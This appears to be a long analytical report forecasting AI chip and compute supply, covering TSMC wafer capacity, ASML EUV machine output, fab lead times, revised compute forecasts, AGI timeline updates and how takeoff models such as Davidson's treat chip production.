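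Suppose the suppliers had only met their plans and manufacturing had still become 1.2x harder each year. Chip area would then have grown 1.6/1.2, or 1.33x a year, and 2027 output would be 13 million H100-sized chips instead of 25 million. With Dean's other assumptions unchanged, the world's stock would be about four months behind his forecast at the end of 2026 and eight or nine months behind at the end of 2027. Halving the production forecast for 2027 therefore delays the 100 million H100e by less than a year. (CoWoS capacity actually grew about 1.9x in 2025, close to Dean's 2x.)

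### Enough wafers for 25 million H100-sized chips

Dean did not expect the supply of logic wafers to limit AI chip production before 2028. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2023, and he cited reports that those lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. He expected capacity to grow by about 15% a year, close to SEMI's forecast for advanced processes.

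At 28 H100-sized dies per wafer, 25 million dies take about 0.9 million wafers. If TSMC made 2.2 million advanced wafers in 2024, as Epoch AI estimated at the time, growth of 15% a year would bring output to 3.3 million in 2027, and AI would use 27% of it. With the same growth rate, AI's share would be 20% starting from Dean's figure of 2.5 million wafers in 2023, and 18% starting from Epoch AI's later estimate of 3.8 million for 2025.

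TSMC could supply 0.9 million wafers even if it added no capacity after 2024, because that is only about 40% of its 2024 output. A summary diagram in the AI Futures Project's *Research* splits the growth in wafers for AI into 1.1x a year from higher production and 1.5x a year from AI's rising share of that production. Packaging and HBM grow 1.6x a year, entirely from higher production, because AI already uses nearly all of both.

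Dean expected the leading AI company's computing power to grow even faster than the world's, because the company would take a larger share of the total. The next table splits that growth into its sources, including 15% annual growth in advanced wafer output.

| Source of growth, 2024 to 2027 | Per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced wafers | 1.15x | 1.5x |
| AI's share of those wafers | 1.44x | 3.0x |
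| Computing power per unit of chip area | 1.39x | 2.7x |
| Leading company's share of the world's stock | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| Leading company's computing power | 3.4x | 41x |

The first three rows describe output, but the stock grows almost as fast over these years. Extra wafers account for only 1.5x of the roughly 40-fold increase. About 10x comes from the two rising shares, neither of which can exceed 100%.

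Supply would be tighter at 3 nm. If output of 3 nm wafers grew 15% a year from 2025 and all AI chips in 2027 used them, AI would take nearly half of that year's output.

### After 2027

Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth of AI chip production from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027. Based on his wafer figures, the slowdown could come later. If AI used 18% to 27% of advanced wafers in 2027 and its use kept growing 1.65x a year, it would reach half of the supply in 2029 or 2030. Dean's timing makes more sense for 3 nm wafers, since AI could be using close to half of them by 2027.

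Fabs could also easily support growth of 1.25x a year. With wafer supply growing 15% a year, AI's share of it would rise only to between 23% and 34% by 2030.

When growth in chip output slows, growth in the stock slows only gradually. If chip area grows 1.25x a year and computing power per unit of area grows 1.35x, output in H100e grows about 1.7x a year. But 2027 output is so large, at 60 million H100e, that the stock still doubles in 2028. If no chips retire, it then grows 1.85x in 2029 and 1.8x in 2030.

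Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that predicted AGI by around 2027. He thought chips would probably be a smaller constraint than electricity, because AI used less than 10% of TSMC's leading-edge output and could take a much larger share. But he extrapolated to a single cluster of about 100 million H100e around 2030, as many as Dean expected worldwide at the end of 2027. He thought total AI chip demand by then would be several times TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity.

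Aschenbrenner wrote that TSMC had roughly doubled in five years and would need to expand at least twice as fast. Doubling in five years is growth of 1.15x a year, and doubling in two and a half years is 1.32x. The second rate is well above anything in the record for total wafer capacity. Even the first is faster than Epoch AI's estimate, in which TSMC's total capacity took nine years to double. Unlike Dean's forecast, Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 therefore requires capacity to grow faster than it has in the past. He expected demand to pay for a huge programme of new fabs.

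Growth could also slow because companies stop increasing their spending. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 3.55x a year, from around 24,000 A100 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at one Texas site in 2026. Their cost grows about 2.35x a year. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay treats as borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would probably require AI to become a transformative commercial success first.

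If spending stayed flat, computing power per system would grow only about 1.4x a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at that rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

A commenter on the essay who uses the same 1.35x and 1.65x as Dean expects a milder slowdown. Once AI has used up TSMC's spare capacity, they expect chip production to grow about 1.3x a year and hardware to improve 1.2x, for a combined 1.56x. The essay's author replies that more wafers don't help a developer with a fixed budget unless the wafers also get cheaper. Cutting chip designers' profit margins would lower costs, but only once, and would save less than three of the 22 years.

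### Later forecasts are lower

According to an early draft of the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031 (a scenario about Europe's position in AI), the AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast of the world's AI computing capacity in 2030 by about a third, from 435 gigawatts (GW) to 300 GW. These figures measure the electric power that the chips and their data centres need.

Dean assumed, following Epoch AI, that computing power per watt improves about 1.26x a year, so growth in gigawatts understates growth in H100e. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between countries. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips are less efficient.

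The old figure of 435 GW in 2030 doesn't fit well with a slowdown to 1.25x after 2027. Dean put the total at 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027, an increase of 33 GW. To reach 435 GW, annual additions would have to grow about 1.8x a year. Either chips would have to use much more power for their size, or the 435 GW figure is based on faster production than the written forecast.

The final version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth will slow from 3.4x a year historically to about 2.2x today and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. Capacity rises from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW in 2031. The forecast compares its 2031 figure with the older figure of 435 GW for 2030, which understates the revision. The draft extended the AI Futures Project's 300 GW by another year to get 373 GW.

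The 1.25x in this forecast is growth in the stock, from 300 to 373 GW, whereas Dean's 1.25x is growth in the chip area produced each year. A stock that large can grow 1.25x a year even if output hardly grows.

The implied growth in output is fairly slow. If capacity grows 2.2x in 2026, the world adds about 36 GW that year. In 2031 it adds 73 GW. Annual additions roughly double in five years, growing about 1.15x a year, which is about as fast as SEMI expects advanced wafer capacity to grow. With computing power per watt improving 1.26x a year, the computing power added annually would grow about 1.45x a year, compared with 2.7x in 2025.

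Adding 73 GW per year after 2031 would bring the total to 435 GW in late 2032, about two years later than in the original forecast. The revision would make much less difference in 2027 because the gap between the two paths grows over time.

### How much the dates depend on chips

In the scenario, progress during 2027 comes mainly from software. The leading company's average computing power roughly doubles within the year, from 7 million H100e in the first quarter to 15 million in the fourth, according to Dean. Over the same period AI systems raise the speed of AI research from 4 times to 2,000 times what it would be without them. The company does no large pretraining runs that year. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.)

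Chips still matter for that research. The share of the company's computing power used for experiments rises from 14% to 35% during 2027. Dean expected computing power for experiments to become a tighter bottleneck as AI took over the researchers' work.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast dates both earlier and later by years, mostly for reasons unrelated to chip production. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

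Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

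In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. They attributed this to new measurements of what AI agents could do and the strong performance of a new Claude model. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026) by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the United States and China agree to delay it.

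By November the same group thought an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, though it would not be surprised by an overall speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

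Lifland and colleagues get from that estimate to a date by extrapolating trends in AI systems' research judgement, in how much AI speeds up programmers and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. None of these simple methods extrapolates chip output. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's main model, which still uses computing power as an input. The model sets the requirement for automated coding in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms.

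New fabs take so long to build that they can have almost no effect on whether AGI arrives in 2027. Forecasts of AGI in the 2030s depend much more on how fast chip production grows.

### What a compute slowdown would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

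Their model has two equations. The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*, and algorithms improve through experiments that use compute *E*:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of compute for experiments. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, then

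**growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g**

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates in the past, they conclude that γ has stayed constant. If it continues to do so, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

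The growth rates here are continuous, so halving growth of 4x a year gives 2x a year. A fall from 4x to 2x would therefore lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The fit flattened somewhat for the largest models, which would mean that extra compute lengthens the time horizon less than the formula predicts. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

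They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

The same formula can be applied to Dean's forecast. Suppose the leading company's computing power grows 3.4x a year until 2027, then 1.7x a year once production has slowed and the company's share has stopped rising. The time horizon would go from doubling every 7 months to about every 16. On this model, the limit on wafers would cause little delay before 2028, but it would delay milestones that are still far off at that point by several years.

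The formula has fitted recent progress less well. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. For compute alone to explain a change from 7 months to 4, compute growth would need to have risen from 3.4x a year to more than 8x, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4x a year. Something else must have sped up progress, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it was AI's contribution to research.

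Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules out a software-only singularity, a runaway acceleration of AI research without more chips, because it assumes that compute for experiments, not human or AI labour, limits research. When they add human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, and AI systems could add research labour far faster. Whether slower chip production would delay AGI by months or by years depends largely on how much that labour can achieve with a fixed number of chips.

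Even if chips are the limit, a slowdown in production would take time to affect AI. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, AI progress will not obviously slow until 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn to use the chips they have already bought, and they can keep improving their algorithms on the same hardware for a while.

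## Could money and demand push chipmaking past its historical growth rates?

Money and demand can raise the growth rate, but probably not close to doubling every year before 2030. If spending matches analysts' expectations, TSMC's total capacity might grow 11–13% a year by 2029 instead of the usual 8%. The number of EUV machines in use could grow 20–25% a year. Fabs take about two years or more to build, so most of the world's wafer output before 2029 depends on decisions companies have already made.

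### Why past growth may not be a ceiling

For most of the industry's history, chipmakers had no reason to expand capacity faster. Demand grew only moderately, and expanding much faster would have left fabs idle, as happened in 2001. Past growth in wafer capacity is therefore better evidence of how fast companies chose to expand than of how fast they could have expanded.

Chipmakers have also learned to distrust booms. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for three or four years. He thinks each company in the supply chain plans for less demand than its customers forecast. If AI labs need a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and some of its suppliers plan for half. He also thinks TSMC would rather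 give spare capacity to ordinary processors than to AI chips, because it expects steadier growth from them.

Solar manufacturers were less cautious, and ended up with about twice the capacity they could use.

AI companies now have strong reasons to pay for expansion. By Patel's estimates, a gigawatt of data centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips costs about $50 billion. The EUV machines that can make that many chips in a year cost $1.2 billion, so even tripling their price would add little to the total cost. Buyers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's memory lines, and some of ASML's customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

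### What chipmakers are building

TSMC expects its sales to grow 44% in dollars in 2026 but has left its capex budget unchanged since the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget is $60–64 billion, the highest in the company's history, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call. This is about 1.5 times the roughly $40 billion TSMC spent in 2025. For 2027, analysts expect capex of $75 billion on average, and UBS expects $90 billion.

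TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six plants abroad. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the pace unprecedented and told analysts that the company did not want to leave business to others.

Even this much spending would speed up capacity growth only modestly. If the $40 billion spent in 2025 raises capacity by 8% two years later, and the cost of adding a wafer of capacity rises 6.5% a year, as it did from 2014 to 2023, then the 2026 budget would raise capacity by about 11% in 2028. The spending forecasts for 2027 imply growth of 11–13% in 2029. If that cost instead rises 19% a year, growth stays between 9% and 11%. All these rates are above TSMC's recent average but below the industry-wide record of 16%.

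TSMC can expand its leading-edge capacity faster than that by concentrating construction there. On the same call, the company said its capacity had historically grown by mid to high single digits a year and that most new capacity would go to advanced processes, according to the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). At 8% growth a year since 2023, TSMC could process about 19 million wafers in 2025. Another 8% would add 1.5 million wafers. If all of them were leading-edge, they would equal 40% of the 3.8 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers made that year. Adding the same number again would be growth of only 29%, because the base would be larger. These percentages are upper limits, since some new capacity will go to older processes.

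The extra money has not yet ended the shortage. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC also makes its own estimate of demand, and this too exceeds what it can make. For the estimate, it looks at customers' finances and the supply of electricity, and it has sent a team to the United States to inspect data centre construction.

Memory makers started later. Patel argues that the need for more memory was already clear in 2024, when reasoning models began to work with much longer texts. Memory prices took about a year to rise, and companies took another three to six months to start building fabs. Those fabs take two years to build, so he expects little new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, SK Hynix and Samsung are getting more output from their existing fabs. Micron has bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older kinds of chips, which gives it a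 building sooner but doesn't increase the number of fabs worldwide.

### How long a fab takes

| Stage | Epoch AI's estimate of the time it takes |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of GPUs | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

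An upgrade takes two years because new equipment arrives 12–18 months after the order, and engineers must then install it and reduce the number of faulty chips. For a new fab, construction alone took about two and a half years in the United States between 2010 and 2020, and Patel puts it at two to three years. Epoch AI adds time for permits and preparation, counting from when investors credibly commit to the project.

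TSMC appears to be faster in Taiwan. 张 reports that in October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, but TSMC may have begun preparing earlier, and a fab needs more time to reach full output. TSMC has also brought production at its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027 and is already installing equipment there.

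A fixed delay does not lower the growth rate in the long run. If companies start building 20% more fab capacity each year and every fab takes three years to build, the capacity they finish each year also grows 20% a year, with a three-year lag. Growth slows if the delay gets longer, and Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this was happening. A lab can rent a few thousand chips within days, but if it needs tens of millions it has to wait for new fabs. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result.

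Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grows 2.2x a year, so a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If each tenfold increase took one more year, growth would fall to 1.8x a year. Epoch AI expects a larger effect because delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment. It estimated that OpenAI had $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030, which implies growth of about 1.5x a year.

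The argument depends on investors waiting to see the returns from one round before they commit to the next, which they have not been doing in 2026. According to Patel, some of this year's capex at the large cloud companies pays for data centres that will open in 2027 and for deposits on gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029. When rounds of investment overlap like this, long lead times slow growth less. The risk of a glut is higher, though, because companies order several years of capacity before they learn whether the first of it paid off.

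Long lead times limit what money can achieve quickly. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

New chip designs also take time to go from finished design to mass production. *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (Negele) examines ways to shorten this delay. A shorter delay would bring better chips to market sooner, but it would not increase the number of wafers produced.

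### Cleanrooms first, then machines

Patel considers cleanrooms, the dust-controlled parts of a fab where wafers are processed, the tightest limit on chipmaking in 2026 and 2027. Suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are already making more equipment, but chipmakers have nowhere to put it without more cleanroom space.

Patel expected the shortage to shift to EUV machines by 2028 or 2029, but it may be shifting sooner. According to Xinhua, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028. TSMC also described equipment as scarce.

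### How many chips the EUV machines can make

Patel starts from what it takes to make a gigawatt's worth of Rubin systems: about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

**75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year**

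**2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines**

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of chips a year. He estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026, and that ASML would make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. That would put about 700 machines in use by the end of the decade. If they made only AI chips, they could produce 200 GW a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that output.

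ASML's plans already exceed part of this forecast. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing the total to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. The second increase would raise capacity to 105–110 machines about two years earlier than Patel expected. By October, ASML wanted to expand further and had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

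The existing stock of machines is large, so it grows more slowly than ASML's output. The table starts from 275 machines at the end of 2025 and assumes that every machine stays in use.

| ASML's yearly output | Machines at the end of 2030 | Growth in machines per year | Most AI chips they could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast, 70 rising to 100 | 705 | 1.21x | 200 GW a year |
| 65, 85 and 110 by 2028, then flat | 755 | 1.22x | 215 GW a year |
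| 65 in 2026, then 30% more every year | 865 | 1.26x | 245 GW a year |
| 65, 85 and 110 by 2028, then 220 a year | 975 | 1.29x | 280 GW a year |

Even if ASML doubled its output in 2029 and kept it there, the number of machines would grow less than 30% a year on average. Some machines delivered in 2030 would also arrive too late to make chips that year, because ASML takes each machine apart for shipping and then spends months reassembling and testing it at the customer's fab.

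Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour may be too low. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* on the SemiWiki forum, user nl notes that ASML's specifications give 165 to 220 wafers an hour for recent models. The user, who claims no expertise in the field, suggests that TSMC may use about twice the light dose the specifications assume. Doubling the dose would at most halve the speed, to between 83 and 110 wafers an hour, which could explain most of the gap. At 110 wafers an hour, 700 machines could make about 290 GW of AI chips a year.

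If old and new machines are equally fast, a higher speed raises the ceiling but does not change the growth rates in the table. Growth would be higher if the machines kept improving. Patel left this out for simplicity, although he says the machines' capabilities, including their speed, have more than doubled since the first models. ASML is also expanding the upgrades it sells for existing machines. But a process that needs more EUV passes per wafer would offset some of the gain.

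Fabs would also have to expand fast enough to use the machines. Making 200 GW of Rubin chips a year takes 11 million 3 nm wafers, nearly three times the world's combined output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. Reaching that in 2030 would require growth of about 24% a year, even if every wafer went to AI. SEMI forecasts that advanced capacity will grow 14% a year.

Less ambitious forecasts fit within the limit more easily. Europe 2031 calculates that EUV machines could make a total of 780–870 GW of AI chips from 2026 to 2031. It forecasts 373 GW in use by 2031, of which 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026. The remaining 343 GW would need only about 40–44% of the world's EUV capacity.

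### Why ASML can't expand at will

The four main parts of an EUV machine are the light source, the optics, and the two moving stages that hold the wafer and the pattern. A laser makes the light by hitting tiny drops of tin three times in a row. The optics have about 18 mirrors, most of them from the German company Carl Zeiss, each coated with many thin, nearly perfect layers. The stages have to line up successive patterns to within about three nanometres. Patel estimates that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make these optics, and that the whole supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies.

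Patel gives two explanations for the slow growth. One is that suppliers have never tried to expand massively because they didn't believe the demand would last. Orders for 2029 and 2030 could change that. The other is that even when they do try, they need years to train people and build equipment. ASML's plan to go from 65 machines to about 110 in two years suggests that doubt about demand was a real part of the problem, but that is growth of 30% a year, still far from doubling.

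Financing would help only if it reached the suppliers that are short of capacity. An AI company that buys an EUV machine for SK Hynix may get its memory sooner, but unless ASML makes more machines, some other chipmaker gets one fewer. Patel imagines an investor paying ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines two years later. He doubts ASML would agree, though he accepts that the offer might encourage it to make more machines.

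Chipmakers could also get around the shortage by making AI chips on 7 nm lines, which can use older immersion machines instead of EUV. ASML plans to increase its production of immersion machines from around 130 in 2026 by the same percentages. Patel thinks companies might use 7 nm lines if they become desperate enough for chips. But he warns that the loss in performance would be much larger than the difference in FLOP, because an AI model would have to run on more chips and spend more time moving data between them.

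His main example only partly supports this. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times faster than its Hopper chips at a given response speed, but notes that both use the same process generation. So most of that gain must come from better design and networking, and Nvidia could bring some of it to a 7 nm chip. He argues that other improvements in Rubin would be impossible at 7 nm.

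ASML's competitors are unlikely to help before 2030. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to make them in large numbers. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production.

### Skilled people

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt analyse what could limit AI chip manufacturing over the next decade. They conclude that, because of shortages of skilled people, manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to bring cumulative computing capacity above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. They think this makes some near-term scenarios of transformative AI less likely, but that manufacturing could still expand significantly.

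That limit of 10³⁶ FLOP is extremely high. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 6 × 10²² a year, so reaching the limit in one year would take 16 trillion H100s. If the figure covers everything the world's AI chips could compute by the end of 2034, the stock would have to grow about 4.8x a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Computing power per unit of chip area improves 1.35x a year, so factories would have to contribute the remaining growth of about 3.5x a year for nine years. American aircraft output grew 2.6x a year during the war, for only four years.

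By comparison, if the stock grows 2.3x a year, the rate *AI in 2030* projects until the end of the decade, the world's chips could perform about 3 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034, several hundred times fewer. Negele and colleagues' finding therefore counts against explosive-growth scenarios but does not conflict with any of the 2030 forecasts discussed so far. Skilled labour could still become scarce at much lower growth rates, and Epoch AI's estimates of lead times leave out the time it takes to train workers.

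AI might eventually do some of this work. But *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay based on more than three years of using AI in fabs, guesses that even AGI would raise annual growth in advanced chips only from 14% to about 17–18%.

### Terafab and a wartime effort

Terafab is Elon Musk's plan for a fab that can process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, but could not quickly develop a process for making advanced chips, which depends on knowledge that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have built up over decades.

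TSMC could supply that knowledge. According to 张, Wei confirmed in October 2026 that TSMC was discussing using Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the fab. An agreement would remove the obstacle that Patel considers hardest and give TSMC more cleanroom space while such space is scarce.

Terafab would not add to the supply of EUV machines. If it made a million 3 nm wafers a month, with 20 EUV passes each, it would need about 400 machines at Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour. At 110 an hour it would need about 280, which is roughly as many as the whole industry had at the start of 2026. Terafab could reach that size before 2030 only by taking most of ASML's output. A smaller version could still help TSMC expand sooner.

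A government could do more than a single company, such as waive permits, guarantee purchases for a decade and pay ASML's suppliers to build capacity they might never need. Epoch AI accepts that an "AI Manhattan Project" might shorten lead times, and notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. But a data centre is much simpler than a fab, and xAI could fill it with chips that already existed.

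If such a programme began in early 2027 and doubled ASML's output from the start of 2029, the world would have about 17% more EUV machines at the end of 2029 than under ASML's current plans, and 29% more at the end of 2030. The effect on wafer output would be larger in the 2030s.

The quickest way for a government to get more AI chips would be to order fabs to stop making other products, as the United States did with its car factories in 1942. AI chips used only a small share of leading-edge wafers in 2025, but at 3 nm there is less and less other production to replace. Patel's interviewer, citing SemiAnalysis, says Nvidia alone will have more than 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027. If so, giving the rest to AI chips could increase their supply of 3 nm wafers by at most about 40%. The extra chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes up three to four times as much wafer area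 per bit as ordinary DRAM.

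## What do takeoff models assume once AI does the work?

A takeoff model simulates how fast AI and the economy advance once AI starts to automate research and production. The main models assume less about factories than their results suggest. In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, chip production grows about 1.25x a year, plus any growth AI adds to the world economy. Epoch AI's GATE sets no growth rate for chips but makes fast expansion very expensive. The AI Futures Project's model takes computing power as an input. The claim that physical production could double in a year or less comes from a separate argument, in which AI and robots build the factories.

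### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long it takes to get from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. Its median estimate is about three years. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three core production functions, for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Chipmaking has no production function of its own. Instead, the world spends a growing amount on chips, and Davidson treats all growth in that spending as growth in production, leaving out the possibility that buyers bid up prices. Better chips enter the model separately, as more computation per dollar.

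In Davidson's model, spending accelerates at "wake up", when investors and governments recognise how much AI could be worth. His best guess is that this happens when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, world spending on chips grows at a continuous rate of 22% a year, which is 1.25x a year, or a doubling about every three years. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he writes that he would be surprised by a rate below 10% (1.1x a year) or above 40% (1.5x a year).

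He got the 22% by averaging the midpoints of three ranges:

| Evidence | What Davidson found | Range he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's growth | Revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019; staff grew 8% a year | 15–30% |
| Munitions in the Second World War | Output mostly grew 20–45% a year, and up to 80% in the United States | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab | 2–5 years, which gives 14–35% a year if the number of fabs doubles in that time | 10–25% |

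None of this evidence measures wafer capacity, which at TSMC grew only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, well below the company's revenue growth. Davidson discounted the munitions figures because countries had refitted existing factories, which he thought impossible for cutting-edge chips. He also called it aggressive to assume that the number of fabs could double in the time it takes to build one.

The 1.25x figure was soon far too low as a forecast of spending, but it is high as a forecast of how fast fabs can expand. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose ninefold in the two years to January 2025, long before AI could do most cognitive work, though much of that growth came from reallocation and higher-priced chips. In the published figures, the world's total wafer capacity has never grown more than about 1.16x in a year.

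### Where the model puts reallocation and delays

Davidson has a separate parameter for the share of the world's computing power used in the largest training run. In 2022 he thought this share could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before reaching a realistic maximum of about 10%. He expected the remaining room to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. In one passage he has the share rise about 3x a year after wake-up, but the 72–75% growth rate he uses in his totals corresponds to only about 2.1x a year.

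The share of chip spending that goes to the largest training run drives some of the fastest takeoffs in Davidson's model. He imagines a company buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and making the largest run 100 times larger, which would not require building a fab. Once the share reaches its maximum, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as total chip spending.

The model is less clear about another kind of reallocation, shifting fabs from phone chips to AI chips. Davidson's estimate of the world's computing power was ten times larger if it included the processors in phones and similar devices than if it counted only standalone graphics chips. He used the smaller figure and called the difficulty of switching production to AI chips a big uncertainty.

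Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of computation per dollar. He expects yearly research spending to grow 17% a year after wake-up, up from about 4%. Cumulative spending responds slowly because it already includes decades of earlier research, and its growth passes 10% only after about eight years. Without help from AI, computation per dollar would therefore keep doubling only about every three years at first.

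The model includes a delay between designing a better chip and selling it. The default is one year, an average across improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. A slower setting uses 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a fab. This delay applies to new designs, not to making more chips, where fab construction time is used only as one of the three reasons for choosing 22%.

### A run of the model, year by year

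Davidson's summary gives no yearly figures for chip output, but they can be derived from his results for the world economy. In the model, extra economic growth adds directly to the growth of chip spending. If the economy normally grows 3% a year, then

**growth in chip production = 22% + growth of the economy − 3%**

Two years before full automation, the world economy doubles every 2.4 years in the median result. That is continuous growth of 29% a year, so chip production grows at a continuous rate of 48% a year, or 1.61x annually. The table repeats this calculation for other years and combines the result with Davidson's figures for computation per dollar. The rows for three and four years are interpolations.

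| Years before full automation | World economy | Chip production | Computation per dollar | Computing power produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.09x | 1.31x | 1.29x | 1.7x |
| 4 | 1.13x | 1.37x | 1.40x | 1.9x |
| 3 | 1.21x | 1.46x | 1.55x | 2.3x |
| 2 | 1.33x | 1.61x | 1.78x | 2.9x |
| 1 | 2.7x | 3.3x | 10x | 33x |

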